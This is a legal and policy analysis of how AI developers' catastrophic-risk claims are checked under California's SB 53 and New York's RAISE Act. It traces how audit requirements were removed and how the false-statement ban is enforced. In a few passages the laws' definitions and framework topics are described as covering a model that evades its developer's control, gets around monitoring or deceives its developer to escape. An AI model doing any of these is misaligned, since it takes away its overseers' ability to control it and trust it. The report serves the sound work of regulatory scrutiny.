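# Checking AI developers' safety claims under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act without mandatory audits

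## The two laws and the safety claims they cover

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's similar Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, address the risk of catastrophe from the most advanced AI models. Both require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing that risk, follow the plan, and make no materially false statement about it. Neither law requires anyone outside the company to check that it has done so. The developer writes the plan, carries it out and reports on how it went, and the main legal pressure to report truthfully is the threat of a fine.

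Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Its main duties took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register with a new state office by then. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened.

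The New York law has changed substantially since the legislature first passed it in June 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared California's law with that first version, which covered developers that spent $100 million or more on computing and banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the earlier text with one that follows California's closely. Much of the 2025 commentary on the RAISE Act therefore describes rules that New York has since dropped.

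### Which developers and which models

The definitions in the New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, match those in California's enacted text almost word for word (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

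A company's duties depend heavily on its revenue. A young company with a very large model but revenue below the threshold must publish a short factual notice about each model, report serious incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk, but it needs no safety plan. A parent company's revenue counts toward the threshold, so a small laboratory with a rich parent does not get this exemption. Companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models fall outside the definition of a frontier developer, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the New York amendment.

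The number of companies this leaves is uncertain. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported outside estimates that only a few models had crossed the computing threshold by October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of covered companies at five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no existing model meets the threshold. This conflicts with the estimates that Singer and Phillips-Robins reported, and it contradicts Brookings' own count, since a company with no frontier model finished or in training is not a frontier developer. The figure of five to eight is best treated as a rough guess. New York's office must publish a list of the large developers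 that have registered, which will provide an official count for that state.

Part of the difficulty is that outsiders have to estimate how much computing a model took. SB 53 addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

Both laws cover catastrophic risk and exclude most other harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, however widely it is given. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a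 serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in the value of a company's shares and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

### What developers must publish and file

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics:

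1. how the developer draws on national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. the thresholds at which it would judge a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic, and how it tests for them;
3. the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them;
4. how it reviews tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
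6. when and how it updates the framework;
7. how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
8. how it identifies and responds to serious incidents;
9. the internal governance that makes sure all this happens;
10. how it manages risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

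Both laws prescribe the topics developers must address but let developers decide what to say about them. As the California legislature considered the final version of its bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explained that the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures and only asks developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. New York's law requires slightly more, because a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

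Once a developer publishes its framework, it must comply with it. This makes the company's description of its practices binding, though the company can rewrite the framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

The second public document is the transparency report, published with each new or substantially modified frontier model. An ordinary frontier developer need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may put all of this in a system card, a technical document that many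 developers already publish with a model. It may also redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it can and keeps the full text for five years.

Neither law requires a transparency report for a model that only the developer's own staff use, because both define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Instead, every three months a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the developer may set another reasonable schedule by giving written notice. In New York it goes to the new office within the Department of Financial Services, and that office must agree to any other schedule. Both states exempt these summaries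 from their public-records laws. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the risk assessments of internal models public, and the Assembly committee lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition.

The statutes require developers to address third parties in both public documents, first by describing their approach to using them and later by stating how far evaluators were involved. Brookings reads more into this than the text contains when it lists "independent assessments" among the things a framework must include. On the committee's reading of "whether and how", a developer could write that it relies on its own staff, report that no outside evaluator took part, and satisfy both provisions. A developer that does promise outside testing in its framework must keep that promise until it changes the document, because it has a duty to follow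 its own framework.

### Four kinds of safety claim

These documents, and anything else a company publishes or tells officials about its models, contain many safety claims, which are statements about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, or whether the developer followed its framework. It helps to treat claims about internal use separately, because they concern systems that outsiders never use. The examples below are invented.

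| What the claim is about | Example | Where it would usually appear | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "The model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon." | Transparency report or system card | The model, preferably with its safeguards off |
| How well safeguards hold | "Our filters stopped 990 of 1,000 attempts to obtain nerve-agent instructions." | Transparency report or system card | The model with its safeguards on, and skilled attackers |
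| Whether the developer followed its framework | "We finished every test our framework requires before release." | Transparency report or public statements | Dated test records, internal approvals, interviews with staff |
| What risk internal use poses | "The copies of the model that write our code cannot disable our monitoring." | Confidential summary to the state | Access to the company's internal systems and logs |

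Anyone with an account can test a released model, so outsiders can partly check claims about safeguards. They are less able to check claims about capabilities, because a refusal from the public version may show only that the filters work, not what the model could do without them. Claims about the framework can be impossible to check this way. If a developer promised to finish its biological-weapon tests before release but finished them two weeks after, the model would be the same, and only the company's records or someone who was there could reveal the breach.

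Claims about internal use are the hardest to check, because the public sees neither the system nor the summary the developer files about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no external party can check its reports. The paper still argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that regulators can consult if the claims later prove false. That argument depends on the false claims being discovered in some other way.

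### Evaluation, audit and inspection

"Outside checking" can mean any of three activities, each of which checks something different. A third-party evaluation is an outside test of a model or its safeguards. For example, a developer might give a specialist laboratory two weeks to test whether an unreleased model can help design a pathogen. The result helps check the claim about capabilities, but it may provide no evidence about whether the company ran its other tests, secured its model weights or followed its own rules on who approves a release.

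In a compliance audit, the auditor uses the law and the developer's framework to identify what the developer said it would do, then asks for evidence that it did so, such as the dated test log or the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. An auditor could do much of this work without using the model. A company can therefore pass a compliance audit and still have a dangerous model if its framework required little. Auditing can also overlap with testing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of leading AI companies, treats auditing as an examination of the whole organisation, with graded levels of assurance and deep, secure access to information.

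A government inspector is a public official, or someone acting for one, who can demand access under legal authority. Evaluators and auditors normally see only what a contract with the developer allows, unless a statute gives them more access.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires third-party evaluations, compliance audits or routine inspections. California's lawmakers removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before it passed. The verification gap is the lack of any legal requirement for someone outside the developer to check its safety claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group says enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions.

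*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives a more favourable account of the same law. It describes SB 53 as an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management while it "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Officials in both states receive filings and the attorneys general can sue, so a government check is possible, but neither law requires one routinely. The state offices must review the reports that developers file on critical safety incidents, but most of these concern harm that has already occurred. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

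New York has somewhat more room than California to narrow the gap without new legislation. Its office can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, a broad power that, according to DWT, California lacks. More reporting would give officials more information, but developers would still write the reports.

California may go further. In November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended that companies undergo independent safety testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement also mentions SB 813, a recently signed law that sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government approves to assess AI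 systems or developers. SB 813 covers who may do this work, but the proposal to make it compulsory is still a recommendation.

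## How the audit requirements were removed

Lawmakers in both states once planned to require independent audits. California's legislature passed a bill with an audit clause in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025, legislators added a weaker clause to SB 53, then deleted it within two months. New York's RAISE Act originally included an audit clause, but lawmakers apparently removed it before the legislature voted.

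### SB 1047: yearly audits from 2026

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and the later SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed SB 1047's audit requirement in its analysis of the bill, *SB 1047*, with audits required from 2028. The version that both houses passed in August 2024 moved the start date up to January 1, 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The developer of such a model would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor would have followed best practice in the profession and regulations from the state's Government Operations Agency, and would have had access to unredacted company documents. The audit report had to contain:

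- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer took to comply;
- any instances of noncompliance, with recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it had appointed senior staff to ensure compliance and given them the power to do so;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer would have published a redacted copy of the report and sent the same copy to the attorney general, who could demand the full text. The developer could redact only what it reasonably needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The bill barred auditors from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, and auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke its rules would have faced civil penalties.

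These auditors would have checked whether the developer met the duties set by SB 1047 itself. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage. It also required them to be able to shut a model down, and it prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An auditor would therefore have had to judge whether the company's care was reasonable, which is much harder than checking whether it ran the tests it promised.

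Other provisions would have made auditing easier. The developer's safety plan had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had met them. The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests.

Alongside the audit, the bill required a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior and sent to the attorney general. The first was due within 30 days of a model's release, or of its first use for anything beyond training and evaluation. The statement had to assess the harms the model could cause and the risk that the safety plan would fail to prevent them even if the company followed it. The signing officer also had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the documents they reviewed and any third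 parties they relied on. SB 53 has no equivalent of this statement, which would have tied a named executive to the company's claims and given the attorney general specific sources to check.

### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, so its audit requirement never took effect. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He thought any regulation had to be based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

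Newsom did not mention audits. He described the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" and creating a new state board, and he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. None of his stated reasons depended on the audits, though his silence does not show that he accepted them.

Newsom's later decisions also make his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 look incomplete. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, and it adds a revenue test that limits its main duties to the largest companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups quoted the veto message against SB 53 on this point, but Newsom signed the bill anyway. Reporters have also pointed to political pressure. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counted 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition to SB 1047.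 Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributed the veto to industry pressure. Neither outlet reported that the audit clause in particular was the deciding factor.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on a replacement. In its final report in June 2025, the group called third-party risk assessment essential. Wiener drew on that report for SB 53, but as of July 8 the bill did not require audits.

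### SB 53 gains an audit clause

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit requirement to SB 53 on July 16, 2025, with Wiener's agreement. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill despite renewed industry objections. The committee accepted that few firms could yet audit AI developers, so it delayed the requirement until January 1, 2030 to give the auditing market time to grow.

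From that date, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether it had substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol, the document that later became the frontier AI framework. The auditor would also have had to report any part of the protocol that was too unclear to assess for compliance, such as a promise that "we will apply appropriate safeguards."

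The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the law and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit team would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models. Within 30 days of finishing the audit, the auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary that fairly presented the outcome. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a penalty of up to $10,000.

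This was a narrower check than SB 1047's, because the auditor would have judged the developer against its own promises instead of a legal standard of care. Fewer people would also have seen the results than under SB 1047. The developer would have had to keep the full report for five years but not publish it, and the bill gave the attorney general no specific right to demand it. At most, the public would have seen an annual state report containing anonymized, combined information from the summaries.

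The same amendments widened the false-statement rule. SB 53 had already banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer managed it. The committee extended the ban to statements about whether the developer had implemented and complied with its protocol. For a few weeks, the bill both prohibited false claims of compliance and provided for someone outside the company to check those claims, but only the prohibition became law.

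### The clause disappears

SB 53 still contained the audit clause on August 20, when the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, which considers what bills would cost the state, published its analysis. The committee reported that California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on its duties under the bill. It gave no separate figure for the audits, which developers would have commissioned themselves.

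The committee decides the fate of many bills at once, after private deliberations. According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 53 left the committee on August 29 with an amendment that weakened it, and lawmakers had weakened it again by September 5. They probably removed the audit clause in the first round. A Transformer article that was online by September 5 reported that lawmakers had removed the clause entirely "last week" and dated the amendment to "last Friday", which would be August 29. The version of the bill dated September 5 did not contain the clause.

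The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed that version on September 11 and listed the changes made since July "to address opposition concerns". The loss of the audits came first on its list. Several other changes also affected how easily anyone could discover or punish a false safety claim:

- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The false-statement rule gained an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.
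- Contractors lost their whistleblower protections. The committee noted that this left out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- Assessments of risk from internal use became confidential.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer.
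- Developers had to report fewer incidents. Under the July bill, any unauthorized access to model weights counted, but the final text covers only cases that result in death or injury.

The committee also mentioned simpler disclosure requirements, and those for outside evaluation became much less detailed. The July bill required a developer to say how far external parties could reproduce its risk assessments. If it hired outside evaluators, it had to disclose how long they had the model before release, whether they were independent, and what limits it had placed on their work or on what they could say publicly. The enacted law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The details required by the July bill would have let readers tell a serious outside test from a token one, which is much harder under the enacted law.

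The September version of the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but the higher figure had applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. Under the July version, the maximum for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. A knowing violation that created no such risk carried at most $100,000, and an unknowing one at most $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first offence. The September version replaced these three tiers with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. This raised the maximum tenfold for a company that knowingly misstated its compliance without creating a material risk.

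The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The first audits would still be three years away even if the audit clause had survived.

### Who asked for the cuts

The clearest written objection to the audits came from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. Its letter to the chair of the appropriations committee, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), is dated August 21, eight days before the bill left that committee. The group called the audits premature even with a 2030 start. It argued that companies had no established way to choose a competent AI auditor, that auditors had no common standards to apply, and that the bill's vague definitions would make compliance hard to assess. It also warned that audits could expose trade secrets and personal data, and recommended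 that companies assess their own systems instead.

The group overstated part of its complaint about secrecy. It wrote that the bill gave companies' confidential information "no protection" in the auditor's summary to the attorney general, but the July amendments exempted those summaries from the state's public-records law and barred the attorney general from including in the annual report any information that would compromise trade secrets.

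Other trade groups made written requests that closely match changes lawmakers later made. In a July letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and their allies asked that transparency reports give only a high-level summary of evaluations and any third-party involvement. They wanted contractors removed from the definition of an employee, and they objected to the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered. The September text met all three demands. They also asked that the ban on false statements apply only to intentional, or at least reckless, falsehoods, and lawmakers responded with the good-faith exception. The letter addressed the bill before the committee added audits, so it is not evidence of the groups' position on the audit requirement.

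The opponents sought at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but the final version dropped even the limited 30-day period in the July bill. The Chamber and TechNet still opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it further, while the Business Software Alliance, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. Anthropic supported it. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduced in September, when the bill no longer required outside verification, the company said SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure requirements.

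Much less is known about the conversations behind the amendments. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Wiener had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had given technical assistance. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* cited a Politico report that lawmakers made disclosures less detailed partly at the industry's request. None of these accounts identifies who asked Wiener to drop the audits or who agreed to it.

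Wiener said in an interview on September 17 that he could not recall many details of the amendments, and his staff declined to say who was involved. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the newspaper then requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee released only letters sent to other committees and withheld any direct communications with Wiener's office under a legal exemption. The available evidence indicates that lawmakers dropped the audits as a concession to opponents, at least one of whom had asked for this in writing, but it does not show whose request was decisive.

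### New York drops its clause and then adopts California's text

In July 2025, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the two states' bills and called RAISE's independent audits "arguably the most significant difference" between them. It said the audits would check whether large developers complied with the act, and used New York's example to support adding audits to SB 53.

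The committee was apparently working from an outdated text. New York adds a letter to a bill's number each time lawmakers amend and reprint it. The committee linked to print A of the Assembly bill, A6453, but both houses passed print B in June, and lawmakers seem to have removed the audit clause between the two. The committee's September analysis is consistent with this. SB 53 had lost its own audits by then, so a New York requirement would have made the bills differ even more on audits, but the committee no longer listed audits among the differences. If this reading is right, the California committee's case for SB 53's audit clause rested partly on a New York requirement that no longer existed.

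The version New York passed in June 2025 was still stricter than SB 53 in other ways. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. It also allowed state officials to inspect the redacted parts of a safety plan, except those protected by federal law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 53 gives California officials no similar right.

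Companies and their allies then lobbied Governor Hochul to bring the bill into line with California's. According to the San Francisco Public Press, they included OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The newspaper cited a City & State New York report that Hochul sent lawmakers a draft that crossed out the entire bill and replaced it with language taken almost word for word from SB 53.

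Hochul signed the act in December 2025 under her deal with the legislature. In the March 2026 amendment, New York kept a few requirements of its own, but most of the text is California's, and it does not restore the audits. The amendment therefore only partly supports a San Francisco Public Press report from the time of the signing, which said that the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, had resisted the rewrite and preserved the bill's stronger accountability provisions.

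New York's legislature had apparently dropped the RAISE Act's audit clause months before Governor Hochul proposed her rewrite. The companies' campaign for California's wording therefore cannot explain the clause's removal, though it may explain why the final law resembles SB 53.

| Bill | Audit clause | When it was lost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Yearly from 2026, checking compliance with the law; redacted report public, full report available to the attorney general | September 29, 2024, when Newsom vetoed the whole bill | Nothing |
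| SB 53 (California) | Yearly from 2030, checking compliance with the developer's own plan; summary to the attorney general | Between August 20 and September 5, 2025, probably on August 29 | A duty to publish and follow a plan, disclosure of any third-party evaluation, and the false-statement rule with a good-faith exception |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Independent audits of compliance with the act | Apparently in print B, before the June 2025 vote | After the March 2026 amendment, duties close to California's and a state office that can make rules |

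## What the ban on false statements forbids and who enforces it

California and New York enacted nearly identical false-statement rules. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. Both laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

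### Whose statements count, and on what subjects

Both acts ban false statements by every frontier developer but penalize only large frontier developers. This limit appears in the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces and in the RAISE Act's penalty section, published as the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). A start-up with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue would break the law by lying about its model's usefulness for biological weapons, but neither act sets a fine for a developer that small. DWT describes New York's penalties too broadly, listing them among the provisions that apply to all frontier developers.

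New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

In both laws, the ban extends beyond the documents that developers must publish to statements made elsewhere, such as in a blog post, an interview or testimony to legislators. On the plain wording, it also covers statements in the confidential summaries about internal use, which only officials read.

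The ban covers only claims related to catastrophic risk, so a false claim that a chatbot is safe for children falls outside it. The exclusion of publicly available information could also shield some false claims. A developer that falsely claimed its model refuses to explain a nerve agent's chemistry could argue that the explanation is in any textbook, so the claim was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

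This limit does not apply to statements about the framework. If a developer promises in its framework that the board will review each release, the rule covers a false claim that the board did so, whether or not the model was dangerous.

### What "materially false or misleading" probably means

Neither law defines "materially" or "misleading". Both words have long histories in securities law, which governs what companies tell investors, and consumer-protection law, which governs what they tell customers. Courts would probably look to those areas of law for guidance, but only by analogy, since neither act requires them to.

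The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's decisions about a product. Safety claims have a different audience, since lawmakers in both states wrote that they wanted to give the government and the public accurate information. A court might therefore ask whether the truth would have mattered to an official deciding whether to investigate, or to a member of the public judging how dangerous a model is. On that test, if a developer reports 990 blocked attempts out of 1,000, the error is probably immaterial if the true number was 988, but it is material if the true number was 700.

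A true statement can also mislead. Suppose the filters did stop 990 of 1,000 attempts, but the testers made only simple requests, and skilled attackers in another test got through half the time. A developer that published only the better result would give a false impression. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that such a half-truth can violate the main federal ban on misleading statements to investors, but pure silence does not. Large developers have less room for silence in a transparency report, because they must summarize their risk assessments and the results.

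Many safety claims are judgments, such as "we believe this model poses no catastrophic risk." Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), another securities case, a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect to know, such as the fact that nobody ran any tests. The Court added that a company need not disclose one junior lawyer's doubts when more senior colleagues had approved its position. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably state its overall judgment without mentioning one dissenting evaluator. The omission would be much harder to defend if most of the evaluation team had disagreed.

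### The good-faith exception

The exception covers a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. An executive who sincerely believed that the tests had finished, but never asked, acted in good faith, though perhaps not reasonably. An executive who knew the claim was false cannot use the exception, even if the claim looked plausible. The rule goes further than trade groups had wanted, because a false statement can violate it even if the speaker was only careless.

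Neither act specifies who must prove good faith and reasonableness. Courts usually expect the party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies, and both acts word the clause as an exception, under which the ban "does not apply" to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could respond by citing the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which describes the clause as clarifying what counts as a materially false or misleading statement. On that reading, the state would have to prove a lack of good faith or reasonableness. But the same analysis also describes the clause as "exempting" certain statements, which favours the state. The burden of proof could decide a close case, because most of the evidence about what staff knew is inside the company.

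The exception depends on the circumstances in which the developer made the statement. Neither act expressly requires a developer to correct a claim it later learns was wrong. If a developer honestly reports a reassuring test result and discovers a month later that the test was faulty, it may be able to leave the report online unchanged. Repeating the claim then would be riskier, because that would be a new statement.

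### Breaking the law without lying

Both states penalize a large frontier developer for any of four things:

- failing to publish or submit a required document, or producing one that does not meet the requirements;
- making a statement that violates the false-statement rule;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

Liability therefore extends well beyond misrepresentation. A company that skips a promised test and says nothing about it has made no false statement, but it has violated the duty to follow its own framework. The good-faith exception does not protect it, because that exception applies only to the false-statement rule. Neither act limits that duty to material breaches, although the severity of a breach affects the penalty.

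This sometimes makes a company's duty to follow its own framework easier to enforce than the ban on false statements. The attorney general has to show what the framework required and that the company did not do it, but does not have to prove what anyone believed. How easy that is depends on the framework's wording. In the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the company and its critics read the same commitment differently.

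The false-statement rule still covers conduct that a developer's duty to follow its own framework does not. A developer that publishes a safety plan it does not intend to follow has not yet failed to comply with the plan when it publishes, but it has arguably made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Both laws require large developers to review their frameworks every year and require all frontier developers to keep the unredacted text of documents they redact, but neither law's penalty section mentions these duties or sets a specific fine for violating them. An attorney general might argue that a document with improper redactions does not meet the requirements, but that argument is harder to make if the redactions were proper and the company later deleted the original text.

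### Who can sue, and for how much

In California, only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalties. In New York, the attorney general may sue, and the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action. A customer, a competitor or someone injured by a model therefore cannot sue under either act over a false safety claim. SB 53 does provide attorney's fees to employees who successfully sue under its whistleblower provisions. DWT's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* mentions these fees for any plaintiff who successfully sues over a violation of the measure, which could suggest that other people can sue too.

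Both acts leave other laws in force. For example, an investor who lost money because of a false safety claim might still sue under securities law, but would have to meet that law's requirements.

California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states set the amount according to severity. It is disputed whether such sums can deter companies of this size. Some legal databases have carried New York's earlier, higher figures. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), for example, gives a $10 million ceiling from the version that the March 2026 amendment replaced.

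Neither act has a rule for counting violations. If a developer repeats one false sentence in five system cards, a court could find one violation or five. Under New York's act, it is also unclear whether a "subsequent" violation must come after a court has ruled on the first.

The penalty sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide only monetary remedies. They don't authorize a court to order a retraction, require a missing test or halt a release. General laws may fill part of this gap. New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general seek a court order against repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, and California's Unfair Competition Law allows similar orders against unlawful business practices.

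New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit on November 17, 2026. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It will also work on privacy, cybersecurity, online scams, chatbots' responses to suicidal users and AI-generated intimate images. The unit is part of the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, according to James (2026) in *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*. The office was still hiring for the unit when EconoTimes covered the announcement.

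Federal opposition could interfere with enforcement in either state. President Trump's December 2025 executive order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and DWT considers both acts likely targets.

### What officials can see before they sue

An attorney general usually needs nonpublic information to prove that a safety claim is false. Such information includes the text that developers redact from published documents and must keep for five years.

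The retention rule has two weaknesses. Unlike New York's June 2025 bill, it gives officials no right to read the text it preserves for their later use. It also covers only what the developer cut from a published document, so a company could delete on its normal schedule the underlying test logs, emails and records of who approved a release, unless another legal duty required it to keep them.

| Information | California | New York |
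|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and transparency reports | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Sent to the Office of Emergency Services; no express provision for sharing them with the attorney general | Sent to the new state office, which must consider sharing them with the attorney general |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Due within 15 days; may go to other state agencies | Due within 72 hours; the office must consider sharing them with the attorney general |
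| Unredacted text | No right of access in the act | No right of access in the act |
| Test logs, approvals and internal messages | General subpoena power | General subpoena power |

The states differ most on internal use. SB 53 lets California's officials share incident reports and whistleblower reports, but it does not mention sharing the internal-use summaries. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The only official who can sue over a false summary may therefore never receive it in the ordinary course of work.

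The two attorneys general also have investigative powers under other laws. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, subpoena records and witnesses when investigating matters within their authority. New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality.

The RAISE Act does not mention subpoenas, although New York lawmakers have included investigative powers in other business laws. Section 458-j of the General Business Law, for example, authorizes the attorney general to take proof and issue subpoenas. Another article published by the New York State Senate automatically brings repeated violations under the Executive Law by treating them as persistent fraud or illegality. Under the RAISE Act, the attorney general would have to establish that the Executive Law applies.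 A single false claim might not qualify as "repeated", though she could argue that it affected many people or came with other violations.

An attorney general can start investigating without proof of a violation. California courts have followed a federal rule that lets an agency investigate on suspicion alone, or just to check that a company is obeying the law. New York courts generally require some factual basis for the inquiry. In either state, a company can challenge a subpoena, for example as too broad or irrelevant.

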